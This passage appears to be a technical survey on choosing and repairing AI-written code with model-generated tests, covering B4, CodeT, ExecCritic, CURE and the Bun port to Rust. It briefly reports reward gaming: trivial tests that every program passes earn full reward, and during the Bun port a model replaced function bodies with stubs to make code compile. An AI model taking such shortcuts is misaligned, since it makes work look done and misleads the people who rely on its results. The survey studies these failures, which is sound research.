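### B4 and the best possible choice

CodeT's score is a rule of thumb. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, a different group from CodeT's authors, asked what the best choice would be if the only evidence is a table of which programs pass which tests. Their model has four unknown probabilities:

- θx, the chance that a program is right
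- θy, the chance that a test is right
- θ1, the chance that a wrong program passes a right test
- θ0, the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test

A correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. For any guess about which programs and tests are correct, the statistical model gives the probability of the observed results. Bayes' rule combines that probability with how plausible the guess was beforehand, and the best choice is the guess with the highest resulting probability.

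Nobody can calculate this probability exactly, because it requires averaging over all possible values of the four unknowns, whose true distributions are not known. There are also too many guesses to check, since ten programs and twenty tests allow 2³⁰, or about a billion.

B4 reduces the number of guesses by treating each consensus set as entirely right or entirely wrong, which leaves two guesses in the cancellation example. It also assumes that each unknown follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for probabilities. Each average then becomes a Beta function, written B( , ), and the score is the product of four of them:

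B(n₁ + 1, e₁ − n₁ + 1) × B(n₀ + 1, e₀ − n₀ + β₀) × B(nx + α, N − nx + 1) × B(ny + α, M − ny + 1)

The set being scored contains nx of the N programs and ny of the M tests. The programs outside the set produce e₁ results on the set's tests, of which n₁ are passes, and e₀ results on the remaining tests, of which n₀ are passes. A large α favours large sets. A large β₀ reflects the assumption that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, which was true of most HumanEval problems the researchers examined. They prove that the error in B4's estimated probability is limited by how far its assumed distributions are from the true ones.

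In the second case in the table, B4 does better than the plain CodeT score. If `>` were right, four wrong programs would each pass five wrong tests, giving 20 coincidences, compared with only six if `>=` is right. With one of the paper's settings (β₀ = 10⁴, α = 10³), B4 scores the right group about 10²⁴ times higher.

The same reasoning fails in the first case. If `>=` is right, six wrong programs each pass five wrong tests, which makes 30 coincidences, compared with four if `>` is right. B4 therefore scores the wrong group about 10⁷⁸ times higher.

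This extreme confidence comes from two independence assumptions. B4 assumes that programs and tests are right or wrong independently of each other, and that each result depends only on whether that program and that test are right. In Chen, Hong and colleagues' simulations, based on data from an older model, a wrong program passes 40% of right tests and 10% of wrong ones. At those rates, a wrong program would have about a one in 60 billion chance of getting the results that all six `>` programs get in the first case. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that similar mistakes can make results correlated and that a misread problem can raise θ0, but they argue that the benefits of assuming a low θ0 outweigh this limitation.

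### When simple rules do worse than chance

The B4 paper also analyses two simpler methods. Choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes less reliable as the number of wrong programs grows, because one of them may pass enough tests by luck. CodeT's choice depends on the share of programs in each group multiplied by the number of tests the group passes. If this product is higher for a wrong group than for the right one, the chance of a wrong choice approaches 100% as the model writes more programs. This is true of the first three cases in the table.

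The evaluation of these methods used programs and tests that Codex wrote for problems from APPS. The results below are for hard problems, where some but fewer than half of the programs were correct.

| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random program | 17.6% | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| Largest group of programs | 15.9% | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| Most tests passed | 29.5% | 22.4% | 16.2% |
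| CodeT | 41.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% |
| B4 | 46.6% | 35.1% | 21.9% |

Choosing from the largest group did worse than a random choice at every level. Counting passed tests did worse than a random choice for two other models on HumanEval. With DeepSeek-Coder, it scored 58.2%, against 65.3% for a random choice. CodeT beat a random choice on average for every model and set of problems, though it can still do worse on individual problems.

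A more exact calculation probably won't improve on B4. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) kept B4's model but calculated the exact probability that each program is right. This never changed which program was chosen in 2,152 tables of test results, each analysed with three standard settings.

Cai also proves that two situations can produce the same pattern of results even though opposite programs are right. Suppose a second business does charge customers at exactly 24 hours, and a model writes the same ten programs and twenty tests for it. The table of results is identical, but now the six `>` programs are right. Any method that uses only the table must make the same choice for both businesses, so it is wrong for one of them.

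### Agreement with the model's own beliefs

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet et al., February 2026) puts these methods in a common framework. It treats a task description as an incomplete summary of what the user wants. The model samples programs and test suites according to how it interprets the description. A selection method then estimates how likely each program is to be correct, based on how many other programs behave the same way, how many tests it passes, or both.

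This is a probability according to the model, so even a perfect estimate favours a misreading that the model prefers.

A method can estimate these beliefs with a "hard" comparison, which counts only complete matches, as CodeT does, or a "soft" one, which gives partial credit, as minimum Bayes risk selection does. Menet and colleagues prove that the soft comparison's estimates are more precise, with a signal-to-noise ratio at least *m*² times as high when *m* test suites are drawn independently. In their experiments, a soft version of CodeT raised GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on quantum programming tasks from 51.3% to 54.1%.

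Soft comparison would also select the right programs in the second case of the cancellation example. The two groups get the same results on 14 of the 20 tests, so the right programs receive much of the credit for the larger group's size. When this credit is multiplied by the share of tests passed, the right programs win by 0.78 to 0.66. In the first case they still lose, by 0.62 to 0.84. The square root, B4 and soft comparison all help when most boundary tests are right, but fail when most of those tests contain the same misreading as the programs.

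#### Ambiguity that feedback cannot remove

The other main result concerns a model that repeatedly runs its code on its own tests and tries again. Menet and colleagues define the shortfall as the difference between the best possible result and the one the model achieves. Over T rounds, the expected total is at most

β√(T × Γ) + T × Δ

Here β depends on the number of possible answers, and Γ measures the model's uncertainty about what happens when its code and tests run. If Γ stops growing, the first term becomes negligible per round. Δ is the loss that remains because the description is ambiguous, and running more tests cannot reduce it.

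The proof assumes that the observed agreement between code and tests is independent of the hidden correction needed to get the true result. A shared misreading violates this assumption because agreement is perfect exactly when the correction is largest. Menet and colleagues describe the theory as a qualitative account of how models behave.

They estimated Δ by comparing a model that used its own tests with one that received the hidden tests. After ten rounds, Qwen3-235B's success rate was higher with the hidden tests by 31 percentage points on hard BigCodeBench tasks and 16 on quantum programming tasks. The two rates were almost the same on problems from the programming website LeetCode, whose descriptions include worked examples. These gaps probably overstate the effect of ambiguity, because a model that sees the hidden tests can fit its code to them.

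Agreement increased whether or not the programs improved. On hard BigCodeBench tasks, the chance that two programs from nearby rounds behaved alike rose from 56% to 73% between rounds four and ten, but accuracy stayed at about 33% over the whole run. On LeetCode, agreement rose from 75% to 89% and accuracy from 25% to 72%. A user who saw only the growing agreement could not tell whether the programs were improving.

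Menet and colleagues also examined all 261,566 tests that the model wrote in these experiments. Only 166 were trivial assertions that always pass, and another 7.2% contained no assertion, so they could fail only if the program crashed. On average, 37% of the programs failed a given test. The tests tended to fall into two groups, one that most programs passed and one that most programs failed. The researchers suggest that the tests most programs failed cover edge cases, but most programs can also fail a test because its expected result is wrong.

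In the first round, 74% of the LeetCode programs that passed the generated tests were correct, compared with 25% of all LeetCode programs. On hard BigCodeBench tasks, 41% of the programs that passed were correct, compared with 33% of all programs. The tests were rarely trivial, but on the harder tasks, passing them was only weak evidence that a program was correct.

### Wrong selections in practice

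In the original CodeT experiments, Chen and colleagues found 53 of 164 HumanEval problems on which one Codex model had written a correct program but CodeT ranked an incorrect group first. They attributed about 20% of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, untested corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem.

Two of their examples closely resemble the cancellation cases. One problem asks whether the length of a text is a prime number. Twenty programs wrongly treated 1 as prime and passed 205 tests, while nine correct programs passed 222. The wrong group ranked first because it was so much larger. Another problem asks for the smallest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Sixteen wrong programs passed 102 tests and seven correct ones passed 96, so the wrong group was ahead in both size and tests passed.

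Chen and colleagues call a test "toxic" if at least one generated program passes it but the reference program fails it. Such a test raises the score of a wrong program. Models whose tests were more accurate overall also wrote fewer toxic ones.

More recent results show that generating more programs may do little to improve the final selection. When Cho and colleagues increased the number of programs by Qwen3-14B from five to twenty, the share of LiveCodeBench problems with at least one right program rose from 89.5% to 93.4%. CodeT's success rate rose only from 82.7% to 82.9%, and was no better than a random choice. Shared errors could explain this, but so could tests that fail to separate the programs.

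Cho and colleagues also counted how often the largest group in their own method consisted mostly of wrong programs. Across seven models, with ten programs per problem, this happened 35 times on HumanEval+ and 78 times on LiveCodeBench. Without the filter that removes programs failing the examples in the problem description, the counts rose to 64 and 151. A few trusted examples therefore prevented about half of the wrong majorities.

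#### Tests from another model

If one model misreads a problem, tests written by another might still favour the right programs. Chen and colleagues tried this by having their strongest model, code-davinci-002, write the tests that CodeT used to rank four other models' programs. Compared with using each model's own tests, this raised CodeT's success rate by 1.8 to 4.3 percentage points for the two other Codex models and by 6.2 to 15.9 points for the two models from outside OpenAI.

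The larger gains do not show that different companies' models make more independent errors, because the two outside models also wrote much less accurate tests and so had more to gain from better tests. The experiment did not include the reverse arrangement, in which weaker models' tests would be used to rank code-davinci-002's programs.

### Finding an input on which the groups disagree

An alternative to scoring the groups is to look for an input on which their outputs differ and ask which output is right. For the cancellation rule, that input is a cancellation exactly 24 hours ahead, and the answer would determine which group to choose, regardless of how many programs each contains.

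Several methods find such inputs but still rely on the model's own programs and tests to choose a program. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) uses fuzzing, which automatically generates many inputs, and then groups programs by how similarly they behave. *CoSPlay* (2026) compares outputs on random inputs to break ties among the programs that pass the most tests. It argues that wrong programs are less likely to keep matching as the number of inputs grows. That holds for unrelated errors, but programs with the same misreading match on every input.

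*BACE* (2026) asks a model for inputs that produce different outputs from two programs whose results have matched so far. It turns each output into a test. At least one of the two tests must be wrong, and *BACE* uses Bayesian updating to work out which. The examples supplied with the problem serve as a fixed reference for the updating and provide some outside evidence.

*ExPairT-LLM* (2025) has a language model choose which of two competing outputs better suits the task. The group of programs whose output wins the most comparisons goes forward, and the method then looks for inputs that split it further. Asking whether a customer should pay 0 or 20 at exactly 24 hours may lead the model to consider a condition it had missed. But if the model still interprets the rule as excluding the 24-hour mark, it will choose 20.

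Someone at the business could answer the same question without reading any code. Menet and colleagues suggest asking the user for clarification when a model's programs still disagree after many rounds. Using the remaining disagreement, they estimated Δ at 27 points for hard BigCodeBench tasks and 12 for quantum programming, below the 31 and 16 they measured with hidden tests.

Both the search and the request for clarification work only if at least one program behaves differently from the others. If all ten programs used `>`, no input would separate them and the estimated ambiguity would be zero, so the user would never be asked about the 24-hour mark.

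## What happens when generated tests guide repair and training

Consensus ranking leaves programs unchanged, so a correct program that fails a wrong test may still rank first because of its results on other tests. In repair, a failing test prompts the model to change the program. Suppose a model has written the cancellation function correctly, with `>=`, but its boundary test expects a fee of 20 at exactly 24 hours. The test fails, the model changes `>=` to `>`, every test passes, and the loop stops with a wrong program. If training rewards the model for passing this test, the model becomes more likely to write `>` and may misread similar rules in later tasks.

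Repair has two opposite effects on the success rate:

change = share of wrong programs × chance that the model fixes one − share of correct programs × chance that the model breaks one

If a model is right 90% of the time, breaking one in nine correct programs cancels the benefit of fixing every wrong one.

### Repair with the model's own tests

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured the overall effect for four models from 2024. Each model wrote a program and ten tests from the description, then had up to two rounds to revise the program. The study compared three kinds of feedback. A *verdict* indicated only that the program had failed. *Details* added the failing input, the expected result and the actual output. A *trace* showed how the program's variables changed as it ran on a test input, but not the expected result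 or whether the test had passed. The table shows success rates on HumanEval+ after two rounds.

| | No repair | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, details | Own inputs, trace | Official tests, details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 88.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 74.4% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 82.3% | 84.1% |

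Repairing code based on the models' own expected results made every model perform worse. Detailed test feedback did more harm than a pass-or-fail verdict, probably because a wrong expected result points the model towards a specific wrong change.

Between 85% and 90% of the expected results were right, but 41% of GPT-4o's test suites contained at least one wrong result, and one is enough to fail a correct program. Since at most 12% of GPT-4o's first programs were wrong, false alarms must have outnumbered detected faults by more than two to one.

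Models write more wrong programs on harder problems, so repair can fix more programs and has fewer correct ones to break. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when the test feedback was a verdict and to 48.0% when it included details. None of the other three models improved, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 55.8% to 49.3% with detailed feedback.

Traces raised all four models' results on LiveCodeBench, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. For three of the models, the gain was two or three problems out of 450, so traces look safer than expected results but not clearly useful. Traces can't pass on a wrong expected result because they don't contain one. The model still has to infer from the description what the program should have done. If it treats exactly 24 hours as too late for a free cancellation, it will accept a trace in which the function charges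 the fee.

### Whether models follow the tests they see

The harm from a wrong test depends on how closely the model follows it. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave five models task descriptions that left one point open, along with three inputs and their expected outputs. For the task "remove duplicates from a list", one set of outputs kept the values in their original order and another sorted them in ascending order. The researchers counted a success if the model's programs for the two sets each followed the rule its set implied on new inputs.

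Across 120 such pairs, the success rate ranged from 11% for two older models to 66% for Qwen3.8-27B. When the description stated the rule in words, Qwen3.8-27B implemented both versions every time. It could write either program but often did not adopt the rule the examples implied.

The models followed some examples more readily than others. Without examples, Qwen3.8-27B chose the first rule in 81% of cases and the second in 15%. It followed examples of the first rule 96% of the time and examples of the second 70%. This makes a shared misreading harder to correct. The model will probably follow a wrong test that matches its own interpretation, and a correct test that contradicts that interpretation may not change the program.

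In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues replaced the correct example outputs in ordinary programming tasks with wrong ones. On MBPP+, Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.9% of tasks without examples, 79.5% with correct examples and 47.4% with wrong ones. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, one of the models that rarely followed the examples in the first experiment, solved about 60% both with wrong examples and with none. A model that makes better use of tests may therefore be easier to mislead. However, the models wrote new programs instead of repairing old ones, and nearly all the examples in a prompt were wrong, which would be unusual in a real test suite.

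Tests that caught more faults were not noticeably better as examples for writing programs. Liang and colleagues compared sets of three tests that caught 92% of a collection of mostly planted faults with sets that caught 62%. The success rates of programs written from the two kinds of set differed by at most 1.1 percentage points.

### ExecCritic: one agent tests, another repairs

ExecCritic, the bug-repair system by Tao and colleagues, separates testing from repair as follows:

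1. A test agent reads the bug report and the unrepaired project and writes a test. It also has to state the behaviour it is testing, the evidence for that behaviour and the other interpretations it rejected.
2. The control software runs the test on the unchanged code. The test must fail because of the program's behaviour, not because of a problem such as a missing package. The agent has five attempts.
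3. The software freezes the test, so neither agent can change it afterwards.
4. A repair agent, which may edit only source code, writes a first patch without any feedback from the test.
5. The software runs the test on the patch. If it fails, the repair agent sees the output but not the test's code, and can revise the patch up to five times. If the test passes, the software submits the patch immediately.

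If the repair agent judges the test to be wrong, it may also submit a patch that fails the test. If the test agent never produces a suitable test, the first patch is final.

Tao and colleagues used Qwen-3.5-35B for both agents and later trained each one separately. They also tried tests written by GPT-5.6 and the official tests from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The table shows the share of bugs repaired.

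| Source of the test | Original repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original Qwen model | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests by the original Qwen model lowered the success rate by 3.9 points, even though the test was frozen and the test agent worked in a separate context and never saw the repair. Tao and colleagues state that separating the agents does not make their errors statistically independent. However, the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from shared errors, because many of the tests were poor. Only 22% of the original model's attempts produced a test that failed on the unchanged code and passed on the human fix, compared with 62% for the trained test agent and 88% for GPT-5.6.

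A model's own tests can help if they are accurate enough. When GPT-5.6 wrote both the tests and the repairs, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, it rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, whereas feedback from official tests raised it to 73.4%.

Tao and colleagues suggest that a single generated test covers too little of what a SWE-Bench Pro task requires. ExecCritic stops as soon as its own test passes, but a typical SWE-Bench Pro task has three official tests that the repair must turn from failing to passing, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified. Another possible reason is that some of SWE-Bench Pro's official tests are overly strict, so feedback from them can reveal requirements that no tester could reliably guess from the report.

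Training raised the combined system from 61.2% to 72.6%. Of that 11.4-point gain, 7.1 points came from better first patches, and feedback from generated tests added the other 4.3. The repair agent still lost 3.7 points when the original Qwen model wrote the tests, so training had not taught it to detect bad ones.

### What a red-first check rules out

ExecCritic's second step is a red-first check, which accepts a test only if its expected result differs from what the unchanged code returns. Suppose a customer who cancelled exactly 24 hours ahead complains, "I cancelled a day ahead and was still charged." The code contains the faulty `>`. The table shows five tests that an agent might write, again with a fee of 20.

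| Time before start | Expected fee | Unchanged code | Red-first check | Correct fix (`>=`) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 0 | passes | rejects the test | passes |
| 24 hours | 20 | passes | rejects the test | fails |
| 24 hours | 0 | fails | admits the test | passes |
| 24 hours | 10 | fails | admits the test | fails |
| 19 hours | 0 | fails | admits the test | fails |

The check rejects tests that don't trigger the fault and tests that copy the faulty output. It would also reject the earlier test that replaced `cancellation_fee` with a mock.

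The last row shows how a test can miss a misreading that it shares with the repair. If the agent takes "a day ahead" to mean any time on the previous calendar day, it may write a test in which cancelling 19 hours before the start is free. If the repair contains the same mistake, the test passes and the program has a new bug.

The check is stronger when the result can only be yes or no. If the old code gives the wrong answer for an input, the other answer must be right, so any test of that input that fails on the old code expects the right answer. A test that fails on the old code can still be wrong if it uses an input that the old code handled correctly.

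The check is much less useful for a new feature. If a function doesn't exist yet, every test that calls it fails, whether or not the test's expected result is correct.

Running the tests in the last two rows on a correct fix would expose their flaws, but nobody has such a fix when the repair begins. Tao and colleagues used the human fix only for training and for evaluating the tests afterwards. Based on their figures, at most 12% of GPT-5.6's tests passed the red-first check and then failed on the human fix. The limit for the original Qwen model is 78%, but this includes attempts that never produced a test failing properly on the unchanged code. Even a test that passes on the human fix may cover only part of the bug.

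### Rewards for better tests

Tao and colleagues trained both agents with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely. The test agent earned a positive reward only if its test failed on the unchanged code and passed on the human fix. That reward ranged from 0.2 to 1, depending on how well the test separated correct patches from wrong ones. The labels for those patches came from official tests, so the reward depended on evidence from outside the model.

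During training, the repair agent received feedback from one official test. The reward was 0.1 for a patch that failed this test and 0.2 for a patch that passed it but failed the full set of official tests. A patch that passed the full set received 1.5 on the first attempt or 1 after revision.

The researchers also tried generated tests for the feedback. A correct patch that failed a wrong generated test then earned 0.1, while a wrong patch that passed it earned 0.2. The final success rate was 70.9%, compared with 72.6% after training with official feedback. The difference may have been small because a patch still had to pass all the official tests to earn a large reward.

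#### Training one model to write code and tests

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each of 4,500 contest problems, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. CURE runs the programs on the generated tests and on trusted tests supplied with the problem. Each program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and a program that passes all of them counts as correct.

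The reward for a generated test depends on how it treats these programs:

- If every correct program passes the test, its reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose six of ten programs for the cancellation rule use `>` and four correctly use `>=`. If the trusted tests cover the boundary, a generated test that expects no fee at exactly 24 hours scores 6, and one that expects a fee of 20 scores −6. A test at 48 hours scores 0 because every program passes it. The formula works only if the programs are labeled correctly. If the labels came from a majority vote among the programs instead, the six `>` programs would be labeled correct, so the test with the right answer would score −4 and the one with the wrong answer would score 4.

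Wang and colleagues derived the reward from a model of test results much like B4's. Let *t* be the chance that a test is right, *r* the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and *w* the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. As in B4, a correct program passes only the right tests, so its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is

μ = t(1 − r) − (1 − t)w

If μ is positive, the correct program will almost certainly pass more tests than the wrong one once there are enough tests. If μ is negative, adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to win. Even when most tests are right, μ can be negative. In the worst cancellation example in the previous section, 15 of 20 tests were right, but the `>` programs passed 14 of those 15 and all five wrong ones, so μ = 0.75 × 1/15 − 0.25 × 1 = −0.2.

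For the same reason, rewarding tests only for accepting correct programs works less well. A trivial test that every program passes earns the full reward. Nunez and Najafirad (2026) call this "permissiveness collapse" in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*. When Wang and colleagues tried such a reward, wrong programs passed 42% of correct tests and 15% of incorrect ones. With CURE's reward, the figures were 37% and 9%.

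CURE improved tests far more than code. For two Qwen2.5 models, the share of correct tests rose by an average of 37.8 points, while the success rate with one program rose by 5.3 points. On Codeforces problems, the larger model's tests went from 21% to 82% correct, but it still solved only 12% with one program. It had probably learned to choose inputs whose answers it could work out. The tests were still useful for choosing among 16 programs, and the success rate with this method rose from 12.5% before training to 25.9% after.

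#### How much outside truth the training needs

Wang and colleagues emphasise that CURE needs no correct reference programs, but it does need trusted tests. *LLM-Based Test Generation* therefore warns against taking "no ground-truth code" to mean "no reference supervision".

Several later methods still use some outside evidence of correctness. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) scores programs only with the dataset's tests. It trains its tester first to agree with a reference solution, then to make wrong programs fail. Nunez and Najafirad reward a test for the information it gives about whether programs are correct, but only if correct programs are more likely to pass it. Without that condition, a test that wrong programs are more likely to pass could earn just as much reward.

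*Code-A1* (2026) trains a code model and a separate test model against each other. Separate models still need trusted answers, because a test model rewarded for making programs fail can write tests with wrong expected outputs. *ZeroCoder* (2026) trains on generated code and tests without any trusted answers, but acknowledges that weak tests can let wrong programs pass and make the rewards unreliable.

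Wang and colleagues also used tests written by a CURE-trained model as the only reward for training a different model. Over 150 training steps, the second model improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. This suggests that a good tester can replace trusted tests for a while. But this tester had learned from trusted tests, so the experiment does not show that two untrained roles can correct each other.

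### When the model supplies its own answers

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) directly tested what happens to a misreading when there is no outside source of truth. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to read "at most n" as "less than n", an error much like the one in the cancellation function. The model then wrote its own tasks, each with a specification, a program and an input. It attempted each task eight times, seeing only the specification and input, and trained on the attempts that matched an answer key.

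In one version, the answer key came from running the model's own program. In the other, it came from a program that the original model, which had no planted misreading, wrote for the same specification. The researchers ran each version four times, twice with a strongly planted misreading and twice with a weakly planted one. The table shows how the model answered separate test questions after three rounds of training.

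| Run | Misread before | Misread after, own key | Misread after, other key | Right after, own key | Right after, other key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, first | 92% | 81% | 26% | 0% | 58% |
| Strong, second | 91% | 81% | 58% | 1% | 28% |
| Weak, first | 75% | 83% | 61% | 2% | 23% |
| Weak, second | 75% | 88% | 55% | 3% | 29% |

The model never learned the right reading when training used its own key. The key contained the misreading in all 1,302 tasks the researchers checked, so training could not correct it. In the weak runs, the misreading became more common, mainly because the model made fewer counting mistakes while still applying the wrong rule. In the strong runs, it became less common, but other wrong answers replaced it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a shared error can survive this kind of training, but the evidence that the error becomes more common is more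 mixed.

Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the first result is almost guaranteed once the model's program contains the misreading. The favourable result with the other key is a best case, because they knew that the other model did not share the planted error. The tasks also required a program's output rather than code, so the exact rates may not apply to joint training of coders and testers.

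Training on the real output of programs did reduce the model's errors about Python itself. Before this training, the model wrongly rounded values such as 54.5 up to 55 in about 61% of its answers to questions designed to expose the error. Afterward, the figure was 4%. Running code can't correct a misreading of "at most" in a specification, because Python's behavior doesn't determine what the phrase means.

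Even a correct key helps little when the model almost never produces a correct attempt to learn from. The training used only tasks on which one to seven of the eight attempts matched the key, so few tasks qualified when the researchers planted another misreading that affected nearly every answer. After six rounds in one run, the misreading rate had fallen only from 100% to 96%.

Correcting "at most" also introduced a new error. After six rounds in the most successful run, the model answered correctly 88% of the time when the limit itself was in the list. When the limit was absent, the model counted too many values in 46% of its answers, up from 7% before training, often because it included the next value above the limit.

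The researchers then asked the model for more tasks in which the list did not contain the limit, but the model kept including it. Sometimes it changed the specification instead, adding phrases such as "the cap itself does not count". When the other model wrote a program that correctly followed this new specification, the program gave the same answer as the original misreading.

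## Checks whose verdict comes from outside the model

In Chauhan and colleagues' experiment, running code corrected the model's errors about Python but not its misreading of "at most". Other outside checks have similar limits. Each can verify only some things about a program, and the rest depends on the inputs, the general rules or the formal specification, which a model often still writes. Using a different model as the tester is not an outside check in this sense, because a model still decides what the right answer is.

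### Crashes, sanitizers and fuzzing

The simplest outside verdict is a crash. Using memory after releasing it is an error whatever the program's specification, and the operating system or programming language often reports such errors. A *sanitizer* adds further checks that stop the program when it misuses memory or report memory that it never released. Fuzzing supplies the inputs. A model may still write the code that passes each input to the program, but it doesn't have to predict any results.

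Fuzzing works well for cases that the coder and the tester both missed. The subscription code that adds one to the year crashes when the start date is 29 February, and a fuzzer can find that date without a rule about leap years. About one start date in 1,461 is a 29 February, so 1,000 random dates have roughly an even chance of including one, and 10,000 almost certainly do.

But fuzzing will not expose the fault in the cancellation function, because the function returns a plausible fee and never crashes. A crash can also be a false alarm if the input is invalid.

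Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript applications, is one example of what these checks find. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that a fuzzer ran the parts of Bun that read JavaScript, CSS and other formats 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Bun's developers also extended their leak detection. In the previous version, each build run in the same process left about 3 MB of memory in use, so 2,000 builds used 6,745 MB. The new version used 609 MB. Neither result measures how often Bun returns a wrong answer without crashing.

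A compiler can rule out some of these faults before the program runs. Rust's compiler rejects code that could use memory after releasing it, except in blocks that the programmer marks as "unsafe". About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in such blocks.

### General properties and metamorphic relations

A *property* is a statement that must be true of every result, such as "the charge is never more than the full fee". A *metamorphic relation* compares the results for two related inputs, such as "cancelling earlier never costs more". A tool can generate thousands of inputs and check either kind of statement on all of them. A model often writes the statement, and a wrong statement can produce a wrong verdict, but the model doesn't have to work out the exact result for each input.

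The table applies "cancelling earlier never costs more" to three versions of the cancellation function, with a fee of 20.

| Time before start | Charge with `>` | Charge with `>=` | Charge with `<` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 24 hours | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The relation catches the reversed comparison in the last column, where cancelling two days ahead costs more than cancelling two hours ahead. It misses the 24-hour error whatever the inputs, because the charge never rises with earlier notice under either `>` or `>=`. To catch that error, the relation would have to specify which side of the limit 24 hours falls on, and a model that misreads the rule would get that wrong too.

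A different relation catches the clock change error. Converting both times to UTC, the international time standard, which has no summer time, should not change the charge. For the Paris booking, the function waives the fee when given the original times but charges it when given the UTC times, so the test fails without anyone deciding which answer is right. The generated inputs must include a weekend when the clocks change. If the business means clock hours, the failure is a false alarm, but a useful one because it reveals a question the written rule left open.

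Properties can also expose a wrong calculation by checking the result another way. In the round trip, the average speed multiplied by the total time should equal the distance of 120 kilometres. The mistaken average of 45 km/h over three hours gives 135 kilometres.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a survey of methods for turning what users want into checkable statements, reports results on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. Language models wrote properties of functions' outputs, which caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that Daikon, an older tool for inferring properties, had missed. The low share is not surprising, since a property usually restricts a result without specifying it exactly.

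### Comparison with an existing program or test suite

*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and reports any difference in their outputs. Suppose a company is replacing an old booking system that correctly waives the fee at 24 hours. The comparison exposes the `>` in the new code as soon as an input falls exactly on the limit, however the model read the rule. But if the old system wrongly charges the fee at 24 hours, the faulty new code passes and a correct version fails. Differential testing also can't check features that the old system doesn't have.

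For small functions, a checker can sometimes compare two programs on every possible input. In *Galápagos*, Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) had a language model write alternative versions of 30 C functions from cryptography and multimedia projects. Each version had to compile and pass the project's tests, and a formal tool then had to prove it equivalent to the original. This produced 234 equivalent versions. The proofs show that the versions behave like the originals, so any fault in an original's logic is also in its versions.

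#### The port of Bun

Such proofs are infeasible for a program the size of Bun, so its developers relied on an existing test suite. Sumner, who created Bun, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. Bun's tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could be run on both versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million assertions. Sumner merged the new code after every test passed on all platforms, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

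Sumner does not say who wrote the tests. People presumably wrote the oldest ones, since the project dates from 2021, before coding agents existed. When Anthropic acquired Bun in December 2025, Bun reported that a Claude Code bot had recently become the account with the most merged changes. The bot submitted its fixes with tests that failed on the earlier version and passed on the fixed one. A model therefore probably wrote part of the suite that was later used to check the port.

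Other tests came from outside the project. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an established program for running JavaScript, and it runs a copy of Node.js's own tests. According to the release notes for version 1.4, Bun now passes 3,743 of these test files, up from about 2,200 in version 1.3, before the port. The expected results are based on how Node.js behaves, so they are less likely to repeat a misunderstanding by Bun's developers or their bot.

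For the port itself, the age of the tests matters more than their authorship, because the suite existed before the translation began. Mistakes in the Rust code could not have influenced the expected results, even in tests that Claude wrote. The suite could also expose shortcuts. At one stage the model made code compile by replacing function bodies with stubs, which will normally fail any test that needs those functions to work.

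The suite still missed some regressions. Sumner lists 19 known ones, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary function call was inside an assertion. Zig always runs such a call, but the Rust version removed it from release builds, so the feature worked in debug builds and broke for users. In another case, the model didn't replace a placeholder number, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

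There were false alarms too. One test required an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 nested tables. The Rust version used less memory for the task and read the file successfully, so the test failed although the program had improved.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, objects to relying on the suite. He asks how tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code could be enough for a million lines of new code that he considers unreviewed. He is right that passing the suite does not make Bun correct. By July, the new version had fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig release, and the suite had not kept any of them out of that release. But for the port, the suite only had to show whether Bun's behaviour had changed. By that measure, 19 known regressions in a million lines is a good result, though the count includes only those that people noticed within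 about two months of the merge.

### People who confirm examples

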